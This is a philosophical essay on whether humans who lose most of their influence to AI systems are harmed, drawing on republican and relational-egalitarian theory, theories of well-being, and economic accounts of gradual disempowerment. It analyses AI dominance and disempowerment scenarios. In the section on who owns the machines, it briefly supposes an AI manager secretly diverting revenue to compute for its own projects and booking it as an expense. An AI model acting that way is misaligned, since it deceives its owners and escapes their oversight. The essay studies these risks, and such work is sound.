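Pettit counts a system as an agent if it can reliably achieve some goal across a range of circumstances, guided by its representations of its environment. This definition is easy to meet, since it does not require consciousness, feelings or biology. Suppose a tax office instructs an AI system to reduce evasion, and the system works out which firms to investigate and changes its methods when the firms change theirs. The system is an agent by this definition, and it makes new plans, as Pettit's local council does.

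Even some simple automated systems might qualify, as agents that only select from ready-made plans. Pettit used to deny that groups of this kind, such as the team of lifeguards in his example, have a will. He now sets that restriction aside and says the lifeguards would dominate swimmers if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim.

The claim that automated systems are not agents is too strong. Whether or not a traffic camera counts as an agent, it doesn't dominate drivers, because it has no discretion in applying its rule. An AI system that chooses its own methods does have discretion, perhaps more than the official it replaces. Sparks and Jayaram's argument then counts against replacing the official, because citizens would again depend on a will they did not control and might again find it prudent to please it. A well-trained AI system might follow the law more faithfully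 than most officials, but republicans do not regard a ruler's good character as a check on the ruler's power.

### Tools, agents and persons

If AI systems are only tools, any superiors are the humans who control them. In the running case, the 99% of income that goes to AI systems would belong to their owners. Most humans would have lost influence to a few other humans, who could dominate and subordinate them in the ordinary way. But there might also be nobody in control of the tools. For example, automated ministries could go on applying rules that no living person can change. People might suffer badly under these ministries and would have a claim to help from anyone who could provide it, but they would have no superior, just as people who suffer in a harsh climate have none.

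AI systems might instead be agents without being persons. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood*, uses "person" for any entity that deserves the kind of moral consideration humans normally deserve, including equal protection under the law and the right to vote. He assumes that an AI system with no conscious experience would fall far short of personhood. But the guardian AI that can overrule any human choice would dominate people even if it had no conscious experience.

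It is less clear that the guardian would rank above the people under it. Villagers who stay indoors because of a tiger fear it and arrange their lives around it, but they are not its social inferiors. According to Pettit, Kolodny accepts that being subject to an alien power may be objectionable, so Kolodny could say that people under the guardian have only that kind of complaint. The comparison with the tiger becomes weaker if AI systems hold public office, because people could obey an AI minister's commands out of habit, address it by a title and serve its interests before their own. Kolodny would have to say that these practices would subordinate people to a human minister but not to an AI one.

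If AI systems are persons, it is hard to see why they could not be superiors. Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argue that two entities can deserve different degrees of moral consideration only if some relevant difference between them explains it, and that some possible AI systems have no relevant difference from humans. Neither belonging to another species nor owing one's existence to humans is such a difference. Similar reasoning applies to rank. An AI person who owned human slaves would be their master for the same reasons a human owner would be, though Kolodny would need to drop the word "natural" to say so. Like a human, an AI person could dominate people, subordinate them, or do both.

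Humans may not be able to tell whether the AI systems that govern them are persons. Schwitzgebel calls an AI system's personhood debatable if one can reasonably think either that it is a person or that it falls far short of being one. He thinks AI development will likely produce such systems, since theories of consciousness and of moral status disagree. People governed by them would not know whether they had superiors. They could not settle the question from their own reactions, because someone who mistakes a machine for a person can feel as much anxiety and gratitude as a human ruler inspires. If low rank harms people through how they experience it, wrongly believing they have a superior could harm them as much as having one.

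### Rank between species

The philosophical debate about equality between different kinds of being has mostly concerned animals. Relational egalitarians object to inequalities of rank, such as those based on race, caste or gender, and have written almost entirely about humans. Magaña and Cass, in *Relational equality and the status of animals*, discuss three obstacles to extending relational equality to animals: animals cannot treat humans as equals in return, they do not seem to have a sense of self-worth that low status could damage, and many philosophers deny that animals are humans' moral equals.

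If humans ranked below AI systems, the only remaining obstacle would be the question of moral equality. Humans understand rank, and a capable AI system could presumably choose whether to treat a human as an equal. Magaña and Cass's replies to the other obstacles still matter, because they suggest that hierarchy requires neither personal dealings nor hurt feelings. Institutions can assign a status to beings who cannot reciprocate, through the rights they grant and the attitudes they express in granting them. If a state gave some citizens political rights out of pity, it would not be treating them as equals. Social hierarchy also wrongs Dalit children, whose caste ranks at the bottom of Indian society, before they have developed robust self-respect. Similarly, people who grew up content with a low status under AI rule could still have a complaint about it.

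Magaña and Cass are less certain about moral inequality. In *Relational egalitarianism and moral unequals*, Bengtson and Lippert-Rasmussen (2023) hold that relational equality does not imply moral equality. If they are right, humans and AI systems might be able to relate as equals even if one kind mattered more than the other. Magaña and Cass suggest that if relational equality does require moral equality, institutions may still have to give each being a status proportional to its moral status. This would often improve the position of animals, but it could justify ranking humans below AI systems if AI systems had higher moral status.

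A relation may be neither equal nor unequal. In *Animals and Relational Egalitarianism(s)*, Bengtson (2022) distinguishes four accounts of relational egalitarianism that differ in what they imply for humans and animals, and finds that a relation can be "non-unequal". The term seems to fit Kolodny's view that a citizen and Indonesia are not equals, though neither ranks below the other. If humans and AI agents were related in this way, an egalitarian could not object to the relation as a hierarchy, however one-sided the power was.

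Sacred animals are a difficult case for that view. Magaña and Cass mention that people have treated some animals as gods. Suppose a society punishes killing a sacred animal more severely than killing a low-caste person. The animal seems to rank above the person in regard, although it is not a person and knows nothing about the law. Kolodny could say that the real superiors are the higher castes whose beliefs the law protects. A law that favoured AI systems over humans would be harder to explain this way if no group of humans had wanted it.

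### Ability, moral status and rank

AI systems could be better than humans at every task without ranking above them. Kolodny holds that authority involves commands, not advice, so a patient who always takes a doctor's advice is not under the doctor's authority, however much more the doctor knows. Greater ability leads to higher rank when people attach power, authority or regard to it, such as by reserving public offices for whoever scores highest on a test.

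Greater capacities do not obviously bring higher moral status. Schwitzgebel imagines an AI system capable of a trillion times more pleasure than any human, and another whose achievements are as far beyond human understanding as cryptocurrency is beyond a sea turtle's. He asks whether people should save such systems first in an emergency, or even give up their own right to equal representation. His post *Superhuman Moral Standing* gives a reason to think not. People who feel joy and suffering more intensely do not deserve more consideration than even-tempered people, and neither do people who are more rational or creative. Plausibly, everyone above some threshold has full and equal moral status, in which case AI systems far above it would be humans' moral equals.

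He also describes ways around the threshold. An AI system might exceed humans by so much that it differed from them in kind. It might have formally equal status but more at stake, which is why utilitarians put humans before mice. Or it might have a capacity that humans lack and cannot imagine. Someone who thinks moral status depends on several capacities has no clear reason to believe that humans have all of them.

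Higher moral status might merit extra regard, such as priority in a rescue, but that priority would not include a right to rule. Most people would save a baby from a fire before a dog, but nobody infers from this that babies should have political authority. An AI system that mattered more morally than any human would still dominate humans if it had unchecked power over them.

### What makes many AI systems a group

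The AI group in the running case might be a single agent, a set of copies or a large number of systems with nothing in common. Pettit treats a collection of individuals as one agent if they openly share a goal and each plays a part in a plan to achieve it, expecting the others to do the same. AI systems organised in this way could collectively dominate humans. Kolodny's reasoning implies that humans could not rank below the collective. But if AI systems can be superiors at all, humans might rank below each member of the collective, as the slave ranks below each member of the family.

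AI systems could outrank humans without cooperating. They could be what Kolodny calls a dominant group, like a higher caste whose members are each superior to people in lower castes. AI systems that competed and disagreed with one another could still be dominant in this sense if officials and courts deferred to each of them more than to any human. In that case, preventing the systems from colluding would not end humans' inferiority.

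AI systems' total share of decisions does not show that they outrank humans individually. If AI systems make 99% of decisions and there are 99 times as many of them as humans, the average AI system has as large a share as the average human. If there are 9,900 times as many, the average AI system has a hundredth of the average human's share.

Copying makes these counts unreliable. Schwitzgebel describes a "fission-fusion monster", an AI system with a humanlike mind that can divide and merge at will. It is one individual on Monday and splits into a thousand copies on Tuesday. On Wednesday the copies merge into one individual with all their memories. On Thursday it splits again, and 200 of the copies then live separately. If each copy has a vote, the system can divide before an election and ensure its favourite wins. If all the copies share one vote, those that want to live separately have almost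 no representation.

In the vote on damming the river, each human has as much formal influence as each AI voter only if the AI voters are separate individuals. If they are copies that count as one individual, that individual has 99% of the votes. Copies may also find it easy to act together, because a copy that knows what it would do in a situation has a good idea of what the other copies would do. The customers in Pettit's café, by contrast, might not know that the others would back them.

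How we count AI systems also affects whether a relation is ongoing, as Kolodny requires. Someone who takes instructions from an AI system every day for ten years may be dealing with one lasting individual, or with a new one each morning that has its predecessor's notes. If it is a new one, each encounter is brief. The person could still be inferior to it, because, as Icardi notes, belonging to a common society is enough for a genuine relation on Kolodny's account. For example, a high-caste stranger is a low-caste person's superior even if they meet only once.

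## Whether influence is itself part of well-being

Whether influence is part of well-being, and not just a means to it, depends on what well-being consists of. Hedonists, desire theorists and objective list theorists can therefore disagree about this question even if they agree about all the effects of losing influence.

### Hedonism and the experience machine

For a hedonist, a loss of influence matters only through the pleasure and pain it causes. For example, suppose there are two towns with elected councils. In one, the council's votes decide what happens. In the other, the votes have no effect because an AI system makes the decisions, but it always chooses what the council would have chosen, and nobody notices. Life feels the same in both towns, so a hedonist has to conclude that their residents are equally well off. If people in the second town found out and felt humiliated, a hedonist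 would count the humiliation as bad for them, but not the lack of influence itself.

More refined versions of hedonism give the same result. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, describes a version on which one experience is better than another if the person prefers it. Near the end of his life, Freud refused painkillers because he preferred thinking in torment to confused euphoria, so on this version thinking in torment was better for him. Some people may similarly prefer the strain of managing their own affairs to the comfort of leaving them to an AI system. But this version counts only preferences between experiences, and being in charge can feel the same as falsely believing that one is. John Stuart Mill held that some pleasures are of such high quality that no amount of a lower pleasure is worth as much. Even if the pleasure of self-government is one of these, people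 in the second town enjoy it too.

The standard test of hedonism is a thought experiment. In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) imagines a machine that could give people any experience they liked, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while they floated unaware in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. Nozick thinks we would refuse to plug in for life because we want to do things and not just seem to do them, to be a certain sort of person, and to have contact with a reality that people did not construct. In 1989, he added that few parents would wish their children a happy life full of undetected deceptions, with an unfaithful spouse and friends who secretly despised their work.

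If Nozick is right, hedonism is false, but it doesn't follow that influence is part of well-being. People in his experience machine have no real friends, know nothing about their surroundings and do nothing, so any of these losses could explain why we would refuse to enter it. But the ten-times-richer humans in the running case can still have friends, learn about the world and act in it.

Nozick also describes a "result machine", which is closer to what AI systems might do. It produces any result in the world that its user would have produced, and makes the user's contribution to any joint activity. For example, it builds the school the user would have built, or casts the user's vote against a dam. Although the user loses no results, Nozick finds "their living of our lives for us" disturbing, because he thinks we want to change reality ourselves. This is a reason to count some kind of influence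 as part of well-being, but the kind that matters is doing things oneself. People could still do things themselves, such as building a school, if AI systems had far more influence than they did.

Hedonists can answer that our reluctance to plug into the experience machine is misleading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that people get more pleasure from activities such as reading and playing games if they don't pursue pleasure directly. We may therefore have come to value these activities for themselves because doing so makes our lives more pleasant. This answer is quite plausible for influence, because control over one's surroundings is useful for getting almost anything else. People would probably dislike losing it even if it had no value of its own. According to the encyclopedia, it is a mistake to dismiss hedonism after a quick look at the experience machine, and the dispute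 is unresolved.

### Which desires for influence count

Desire theorists have a simpler explanation of what is wrong with the machine. Its users want to write a novel and don't. By the same reasoning, losing influence is bad for people who want influence, and worse the more strongly they want it. On the standard version of the theory, it is bad for them even if they never find out that they have lost it. The second town is therefore worse than the first for anyone who wants the council's votes to count.

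Desire theorists usually count only desires for things wanted for their own sake. *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Heathwood 2014) gives the example of a woman who wants snow in the mountains only because she plans to ski there. If she cancels the trip, the snow does her no good. Similarly, many people may want a vote only as a means to safe streets and good hospitals. On this view, if AI systems provided these anyway, losing the vote would not make such people worse off, though it would still be a loss for people who want to govern themselves for its own sake.

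It is also unclear whether people benefit from getting what they want for the world at large. Parfit imagines sympathizing with a sick stranger and strongly wanting her to recover. They never meet again, and she recovers without his knowing. This does not seem to make Parfit's life go better. He therefore considers a "Success Theory", which counts only desires about one's own life. On this theory, an exile who merely wants his children to do well is no worse off if an avalanche kills one of them without his knowledge. But if he tried hard to prepare them for life and his own mistakes ruin their lives, his life has gone worse because he has failed at something he wanted to do.

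On this theory, someone who only hopes that humans will stay in charge of the world loses nothing if they don't, but someone who spent decades campaigning for it and failed partly through her own mistakes does. People can't avoid this result by rephrasing their hope as a desire to live in a world that humans govern. Parfit rejects a similar rephrasing in his example of an exile, who might claim to want the life of someone whose children do well.

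Overvold (1980), in *Self-interest and the Concept of Self-sacrifice*, proposes a more exact test. A desire is relevant to someone's interests only if what they desire could not be true at a time when they didn't exist. For anyone now alive, the desire that humans hold most public offices in 2100 fails this test, because it could be fulfilled after they died, while the desire to have as many votes as any AI system passes. Heathwood objects that the test excludes too much, since sports fans seem to benefit when their team wins, and the team could win without them. Many people might feel about humanity's place in the world as fans feel about their team. Heathwood proposes instead to count only desires whose fulfilment affects the person's awareness. This would let the fans benefit, but it would again make undetected losses of influence harmless.

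Barrett (2025), in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, thinks Overvold's test also includes too much. Doing one's duty requires one to exist, so the test would count a soldier's wish to do his duty as part of his own good even if doing it ruined him. Barrett proposes that a desire has both an object, which is what one wants, and a target, the person for whose sake one wants it. A father may want his daughter to win an award for her sake or for his own, and her winning benefits him only if he wants it for his own. On this view, if two people want human influence equally strongly, one for humanity's sake and the other for their own, only the second would be worse off without it.

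### Wanting to be equal, or to be ahead

People may also want influence relative to others, such as at least as much say as any AI system, whatever the absolute amount. If such desires count, relative influence is part of that person's well-being, and being able to do more on their own would not satisfy the desire. This is the most direct way a theory of well-being could make a smaller share of influence bad in itself.

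A desire for equality with AI systems can be satisfied by weakening AI systems as well as by strengthening humans. Suppose an accident destroyed most of what AI systems could do and left humans exactly as capable as before. On a desire theory, people who wanted equality for its own sake would then be better off in one respect, though they could do nothing new. A desire theorist can accept this, since the same is true of a runner who wins because her rival trips. Anyone who finds it implausible has a reason to doubt that satisfying a desire for equality is always good for the person who has it.

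Desires can also conflict. In another of Parfit's examples, someone offers you an unlimited supply of a harmless drug that gives no pleasure but makes you intensely want another dose every morning. If we add up satisfied desires, accepting the offer makes your life better, which Parfit finds implausible. He prefers to count only global desires, which are about one's whole life or a large part of it. AI systems might similarly create thousands of small wants and satisfy each one immediately. People who would rather run their own lives could then be worse off even though those wants were satisfied. However, not everyone has global desires, and some who do may want a comfortable life more than an influential one.

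Desires also change. Heathwood describes someone who wants for years to go skydiving at forty but dreads it when the day comes. It seems better for him not to jump, which suggests that we can ignore desires he no longer has. So if AI systems took over, people who had grown up expecting to have a say might lose a great deal, but their grandchildren might never want a say.

### When people want less because they can get less

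It would be strange if having less influence stopped harming people simply because they gave up wanting more. In *Sour Grapes*, Elster (1983) discusses the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. If well-being is only a matter of getting what you want, the fox loses nothing when someone keeps the grapes from him, because he doesn't want them. But he thinks they are sour only because he is convinced he can't have them. Elster calls wants formed this way adaptive preferences, and asks why a society should be guided by wants that its own restrictions have shaped.

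Sen (1985) argues in *The Standard of Living* that oppressed people may not dare to want things that more fortunate people want with confidence. Their modest desires may be easy to satisfy, but satisfying those desires does not show that they are doing well. Sen also separates desiring from valuing, since someone can still value a thing after learning to be happy without it. He raises the same objection to hedonism, because social conditioning can make people content with lives of illness and overwork.

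Suppose that two generations after AI systems took over, hardly anyone wants to vote on anything. Whether this is an adaptive preference depends on the definition. Elster defines adaptive preferences by how they form, so the indifference would be adaptive if people had stopped caring, perhaps without realising it, because they knew their votes would achieve nothing. In LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, Ingrid Robeyns describes a different definition by the philosopher Serene Khader. Khader counts a preference as adaptive if it is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, was formed in conditions that were bad for flourishing, and is one we don't think the person would have formed in better conditions. By this definition, indifference to voting is adaptive only if flourishing requires influence, so using the definition to prove that people need influence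 would be circular.

People can also lack interest in power without being resigned. Most of us don't want to manage the local water supply, and not because we have given up hope of doing so. Khader warns that outsiders may fail to recognise forms of flourishing unlike their own, or may mistake a sensible trade-off for a distorted preference. The evidence on whether people adapt their wants to deprivation is mixed. Robeyns reports that Tania Burchardt, using data on British people born in 1970, found that past deprivation strongly influenced whether sixteen-year-olds who were able to stay in full-time education chose to do so. David Clark, reviewing research on poor countries, found only limited support for the idea that poor people adapt their wants.

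Desire theorists can deal with some of these cases without saying that influence is good for everyone. Parfit proposes that we consider the desires a person would have in each of the alternatives open to them. He imagines choosing between a party and an evening with *King Lear*. Afterwards he would be mildly glad if he had chosen the party and very glad if he had chosen the play, so the play gives him the better evening. People under AI rule might be mildly content without a vote, but would have been very glad of one if they had grown up with it. They would then be worse off in that respect without noticing. The comparison could also go the other way, if people who had to make political decisions found them a tedious duty.

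People's present desire for influence deserves similar scrutiny. They have learned it in societies where those without influence have often had good reason to be afraid. The desire might be an adaptation to that danger, and might fade if the danger faded.

### Influence on an objective list

An objective list theorist can say that influence is good for people whether or not they want or enjoy it. Parfit's examples of possible goods include rational activity and developing one's abilities, and his examples of bads include manipulation, deception and the loss of liberty or dignity. Overvold lists power with knowledge and achievement as things that may be valuable in themselves. If power is on the list, losing influence is bad in itself. But the list could include power without including having more power than others, so we have to check whether each proposed good requires a share of the total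 or only a sufficient amount.

Many philosophers find it hard to believe that something can benefit a person who has no interest in it. Some therefore accept hybrid theories, on which a good from the list benefits people only if they want or enjoy it. On such a theory, influence would not in itself benefit people who neither wanted nor enjoyed it, and the problem of adaptive preferences would return.

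**Control over one's environment.** In *The Central Capabilities*, Nussbaum (2011) defines capabilities as what a person is able to do and to be. Her list of central capabilities includes control over one's environment, both political (being able to participate effectively in the political choices that govern one's life) and material (covering property and work). A capability is an opportunity that people may decline. Someone who is fasting eats as little as someone who is starving, but could choose to eat. Similarly, a citizen who never votes still has an option that a citizen without the right to vote lacks. Nussbaum holds that such options are valuable even if they are never used, because options are freedoms and freedom has intrinsic value.

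Nussbaum distinguishes internal capabilities, such as the skill to argue about politics, from combined capabilities, which also require circumstances that let people use the skill. Well-educated people under AI rule could have the first without the second. Her goal is to bring everyone above a threshold of combined capability, which she calls a "minimum threshold conception of justice" in an interview with Singapore's Civil Service College. A threshold only requires that people have enough, but some of the capabilities she lists are comparative, since she wants people to be able to hold property and seek work on an equal basis with others. Effective political participation may also depend on how much influence everyone else has, because a group with 1% of the votes might never change a result.

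Nussbaum uses her approach to say what governments owe people, and deliberately avoids giving a full account of what makes a life good. Her approach therefore can't show by itself that people are worse off. A society could fall short of her standard of justice while its members had excellent lives according to some other theory.

**Autonomy.** Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), describes autonomous people as part authors of their own lives. They need the mental abilities to form and carry out plans, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. Raz gives two examples of people without adequate options. A man trapped in a pit has enough food but can make only trivial choices, such as when to eat and sleep. A woman on an island is hunted by a fierce animal, and every choice she makes affects whether she survives, so she can think of nothing else.

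An adequate range of options is again a matter of having enough. If AI systems left people free to choose among careers, partners, places and beliefs, each person's options might be better than they are today, whatever AI systems could do elsewhere. Independence requires that people not be coerced or manipulated. This doesn't depend on their share of influence either, since someone with a large share could be manipulated and someone with a tiny share could be left alone. Raz also thinks that people need autonomy to do well in societies like ours because so much in them, from marriage to work, depends on individual choice. His view therefore allows that people could do well with less autonomy in societies organised differently.

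**Achievement.** If it is good for people to accomplish difficult things through their own efforts, the result machine deprives them of something valuable even though it produces every result they wanted. Most achievements don't require being better than others. A climber who walks to a summit has achieved something even if a helicopter could have made the trip in minutes. But some achievements require being first, or contributing what nobody else would have contributed. A scientist who wants to discover a cure can't do so if an AI system found it last year. She can work it out again, and may learn as much, but her work won't help any patient who couldn't already be cured. Achievements of this kind depend on how capable others are, although AI systems could put them out of her reach by being better at science, without having any power over her.

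**Self-respect.** John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), includes the social bases of self-respect among the primary goods. These goods are useful to people whatever their plan of life, so a list of them is not a theory of well-being. People with self-respect believe that their plans are worthwhile and that they can carry them out, and Rawls thinks that without it little seems worth doing. He expects citizens in a just society to find support for it in equal basic rights that everyone publicly acknowledges, and in groups of people who appreciate what they do. Members of a local choir can appreciate one another's singing even if an AI system sings better. Equal rights are comparative, but someone can have them with little of the total influence. A law that openly ranked humans below AI systems would damage this basis of self-respect, while a large population of AI systems with the same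 rights as humans might not.

### Having less, and having too little

Having a smaller share than others can leave someone without a sufficient amount. Sen (1983), in *Poor, Relatively Speaking*, distinguishes achieving less than others from achieving absolutely less because one has fallen behind them. Someone who can buy only one Cadillac a day when everyone else can buy two has less than others but isn't poor. But in a society where most families own cars, public transport may be so bad that a family without a car can't get around, so it has absolutely less mobility because other families own cars.

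Sen takes another example from Adam Smith, who observed that in eighteenth-century England even the poorest respectable person would be ashamed to appear in public without leather shoes. The need to avoid shame stays the same, but what it takes to meet that need depends on what others have. Sen thinks the same is true of self-respect and taking part in the life of the community, and that both usually require more resources as a society grows richer.

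Influence could follow the same pattern. To get a fair hearing in court, a person may need only a competent lawyer if the other side has one, but a very advanced AI advocate if the other side has that. If humans could afford such help, their smaller share of influence would still be enough. If AI systems raised the requirements faster than human incomes rose, people could fall below the threshold for taking part in public life even as they became able to do more in private. A list theorist who cares only about having enough would then object to the loss of share because it reduced people's absolute influence over particular matters.

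### What strict entailment would require

People with less influence are not necessarily worse off, even if influence is part of well-being. In his lectures on the standard of living, Sen describes a "dominance partial ordering", which ranks one life above another if it has more of some good and no less of any other. If one life has more income and the other has more influence, this ordering doesn't rank them, and we have to decide how much each good is worth. Lower influence entails lower well-being only if influence is part of well-being, the relative amount matters, and no gain in other goods can make up for the loss.

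A simple function shows how demanding the last condition is. Let

W = ln(income) + b × share

where W is well-being, income is a multiple of the old average, share is the fraction of all influence that humans hold, and b is the weight we give to that share. Because of the logarithm, each doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being. This function is only an illustration. Nobody has measured b, and well-being may not have this form at all.

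In the running case, income rises from 1 to 10 and the share falls from 1 to 0.01. Well-being goes from ln(1) + b, which is b, to ln(10) + 0.01b, which is about 2.303 + 0.01b. Well-being therefore falls only if b exceeds 2.303 / 0.99, or about 2.33. If b is 5, income would have to rise about 141-fold to make up for the lost share, so world output would have to grow about 14,100-fold.

The threshold is lower if humans could instead have excluded AI systems and kept all the influence while output only tripled, because keeping control would then also have brought some growth. Well-being in that alternative would have been ln(3) + b, so humans are worse off than they would have been if b, the weight on influence, is greater than about 1.22.

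However large b is, a high enough income can compensate for lost influence, since a logarithm has no upper limit. Strict entailment is therefore impossible on this function. It becomes possible if the benefits of income have an upper limit, for example if ln(income) is replaced with 1 − 1/income, which rises towards 1 but never reaches it. No income can then make up for a fall in the share from 1 to 0.01 if b is at least about 1.01. For people to be worse off at every share below one half, however rich they became, b would have to be at least 2. So a defender of strict entailment can give influence a finite value, as long as all other goods together, in unlimited quantities, could never add as much to a life as losing influence takes away.

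Both functions are also based on the assumption that humans' collective share of influence affects how well each person's life goes. If we used each person's own share instead, with eight billion people, b in the logarithmic function would have to exceed about 19 billion for the average person in the running case to be worse off.

### Whether influence is beyond compensation

Some philosophers think that nothing can compensate for the loss of certain goods. Kraut (2024) discusses J. M. E. McTaggart's puzzle about an oyster that feels no pain and only the mildest pleasure. If pleasures simply add up, an oyster that lived long enough would have more well-being than the best human life of normal length. Many people reject this conclusion. Parfit similarly denies that any number of years barely worth living would be better for him than fifty years of love, achievement and great happiness. Someone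 could argue that running one's own life is likewise a different kind of good from comfort, so no amount of comfort can replace it. This argument gets some support from Nussbaum's claim that the central capabilities differ in quality and that no single scale can measure them without distortion. Many people would also refuse to become slaves whatever they were offered in return, and it is hard to call them irrational.

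But the oyster lacks almost everything that makes a human life good, including friendship, knowledge and love. People who have lost their share of influence to AI systems could still have all of these, and great wealth might give them more time to pursue them. Someone can therefore reject the oyster's life without thinking that influence outweighs all other goods combined.

People also often give up influence for other things. They move to countries where they can't vote, or leave their own businesses for better-paid jobs under a manager. They might be making a mistake, but if nothing could make up for lost influence, it would be a mistake to give up even a little of it for a cure for a painful disease. A defender of that view can avoid this implication by claiming only that nothing makes up for falling below some minimum. That version explains why slavery seems so bad, since slaves lose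 control of their own bodies, work and families. But the minimum is an absolute amount of influence, so someone with a very small share of a very large total may still be above it.

Population growth is a further problem for the view that a person's share of influence matters in itself. The number of humans doubled from about four billion in 1974 to eight billion in 2022, so the average person's share of human influence halved. Few people would say this alone made anyone's life worse. A defender could reply that the newcomers were other people's equals, and that what matters is having as much say as anyone else. But then the good is equal standing, which people can have with a very small share of the total.

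## Whether a smaller share of power means fewer material goods

Even if influence is not part of well-being, people may need it to get food, housing and medical care. Perhaps governments and companies provide for people mainly because they need people, and would stop if they no longer did. Kulveit and colleagues give the most detailed version of this argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They think AI could remove the need gradually, without any coordinated attempt by AI systems to seize power.

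### Why institutions provide for people

The argument that less power would mean fewer material goods starts with the economy. For over a century, about 60% of US output has gone to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. A shopper can buy coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas earn money by supplying it, whether or not they care about her, and she can pay for it mainly because she earns money too. If AI systems do the work more cheaply, most of the money stops going to workers, and companies have less reason to make what workers want.

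States also need workers to tax, officials to run the administration, soldiers and police, and enough consent that most people obey the law voluntarily. Kulveit and colleagues think these needs explain much of why states came to educate their citizens and give them political rights. Even a dictator depends on police officers who might refuse an order. Rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue, need their citizens less and can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies and had automated police and soldiers would need its citizens even less.

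Culture has had a similar safeguard, because beliefs that ruined the people who held them tended to disappear when their communities failed. AI systems that create and spread ideas could keep such beliefs alive without human believers. In an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, David Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper, gave the example of a few people living in luxury on an acre of land. The rest of society might come to see this as decadent, because the same land and energy could support millions of digital minds that seem more deserving.

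Losses of economic and political power can reinforce each other. Suppose a government replaces lost wages with payments funded by taxes on AI companies. People then depend on the state for their income, and the state no longer relies on taxing their wages. The payments will continue only if the state stays responsive to its citizens, and it now has one less reason to do so. AI companies can also spend part of their growing wealth on changing laws and public opinion in their favour.

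Kulveit and colleagues allow that humans could lose influence to AI without becoming poor. In what they call relative disempowerment, humans stay wealthy through investments or government payments while a growing part of the economy serves AI systems. In absolute disempowerment, humans struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy looks rich. AI systems might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or producers might stop maintaining the supply chains for goods that only humans want. Entertainment could still be cheap, since it would take little more than computation.

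The argument gives good grounds for thinking that some reasons to provide for people would weaken, but provision would end only if no other reason were strong enough. Wealthy states already support people who will never work again, but many of those people vote and have relatives who work, so we can infer little from their treatment about a world where hardly anyone's work is useful. The argument also assumes that AI keeps improving until it can replace people in nearly every role. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption that accounts of gradual disempowerment share. If progress stopped earlier, workers in the roles AI couldn't fill might be in great demand.

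### What happened to the aristocracy

Barnett replied that a group can lose relative power without its members becoming worse off. His main example was the aristocracy, whose influence declined as industry grew. Because the economy was growing, an individual aristocrat could have a smaller share of the country's wealth and still live as well as before. Barnett expects humans to live much as pensioners do now, on savings, investments and government payments. When others asked why far more powerful AI systems would respect human property, he answered that each of us is already far weaker than everyone else combined, but the law still protects us.

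Barnett also pointed out that industrialisation benefited most people who weren't aristocrats. That may show that the aristocracy's decline was good overall, but it doesn't show that aristocrats themselves were unharmed.

Duvenaud told Wiblin that, as far as he understands, aristocrats ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms as they lost power, while society became much richer. Neither he nor Barnett gives figures, and both could be right about different families, since a landowner with coal under his fields had better prospects than one who only grew wheat. It also counts against Barnett that the industrialists who displaced the aristocracy were human, so the new economy made cloth, railways and medicines that aristocrats could use. An economy that mainly served AI systems might make little that humans want.

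The blogger Beren uses the same history to argue that owning capital will not keep humans in control. Landowners began the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and political power, at a time when factories and railways needed enormous investment. They still lost their dominance within one or two centuries. Capital changed form, and much of the growth came from new companies that outsiders could not easily buy into. Landowners also knew too little about industry to charge factory owners the full value of a site. Even people who bought shares had little control, because managers know far more about a company than its shareholders do. Beren expects all these problems to recur with AI.

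Small losses are enough to produce this decline. If newcomers capture 1% of the original owners' share in each round of growth, the owners have about 37% of the total after a hundred rounds and 1% after 458. If newcomers capture half each time, the owners have less than 1% after seven rounds. But a smaller share need not mean less wealth. If the economy doubles in each round, owners who lose 1% of their share still have 1.98 times as much wealth as in the round before, and owners who lose half have exactly as much. Beren thinks that almost all humans might live in abundance while their share of the economy shrinks towards zero.

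### Who would own the machines

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson agrees that humans would stop earning wages but doubts they would lose their economic power. Humans own the machines now, so they would receive the income from them. Competition doesn't obviously change this, because people can let their AI systems run a business unsupervised and still own the profits. If AI systems did earn wages, people could cheaply run more copies until wages fell to the cost of running them, leaving the AI systems nothing to save. If they earned more than that, governments could tax away over half of it and give the money to humans.

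Even if competition keeps average AI wages low, some AI systems might still accumulate wealth, just as some companies grow very large although competition pushes down profits. Davidson's argument also works best if AI systems serve their owners faithfully. If an AI manager spends a firm's revenue on computing power for its own projects and records this as a business expense, the owner never receives the money and the government can't tax it as profit.

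Davidson expects economic power to stay with humans but to become concentrated in very few of them. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel give figures that suggest how few. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or negative wealth, and 42% owned no stocks in 2022. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same amount) to 1 (one person has everything). In the US it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and apparently well over 0.9 for publicly traded stock. If all income came from capital, incomes would become at least roughly as unequal as wealth is now. It may make little difference to someone with no capital whether AI systems or a few billionaires own the machines.

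Such a person would depend on redistribution. Trammell and Patel think this could become easier in one way, since high taxes would no longer discourage people from working. But capital can move abroad more easily than workers can. Robot factories don't need a local workforce, so their owners could build them wherever taxes were lowest, and governments would have to coordinate to tax them effectively.

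It is also unclear whether governments would want to. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that states would have no incentive to care about humans once capital could replace their labour, and that radical equalising measures are unlikely. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) concludes that governments should legislate to tax AI before they lose all incentive to do so. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a special kind of corporation for AI systems, is more optimistic about disempowerment, arguing that humans could still vote, regulate AI and redistribute its profits. Humans would formally keep these powers, but Kulveit and colleagues doubt that votes would still control what states do.

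Even people who own capital would depend on the state in a new way. A worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, but someone who can't work and loses her investments may have nothing. In *Dos Capital*, a reply to Trammell and Patel, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that economic arguments about AI often rest on unstated assumptions, including that others will respect property claims indefinitely.

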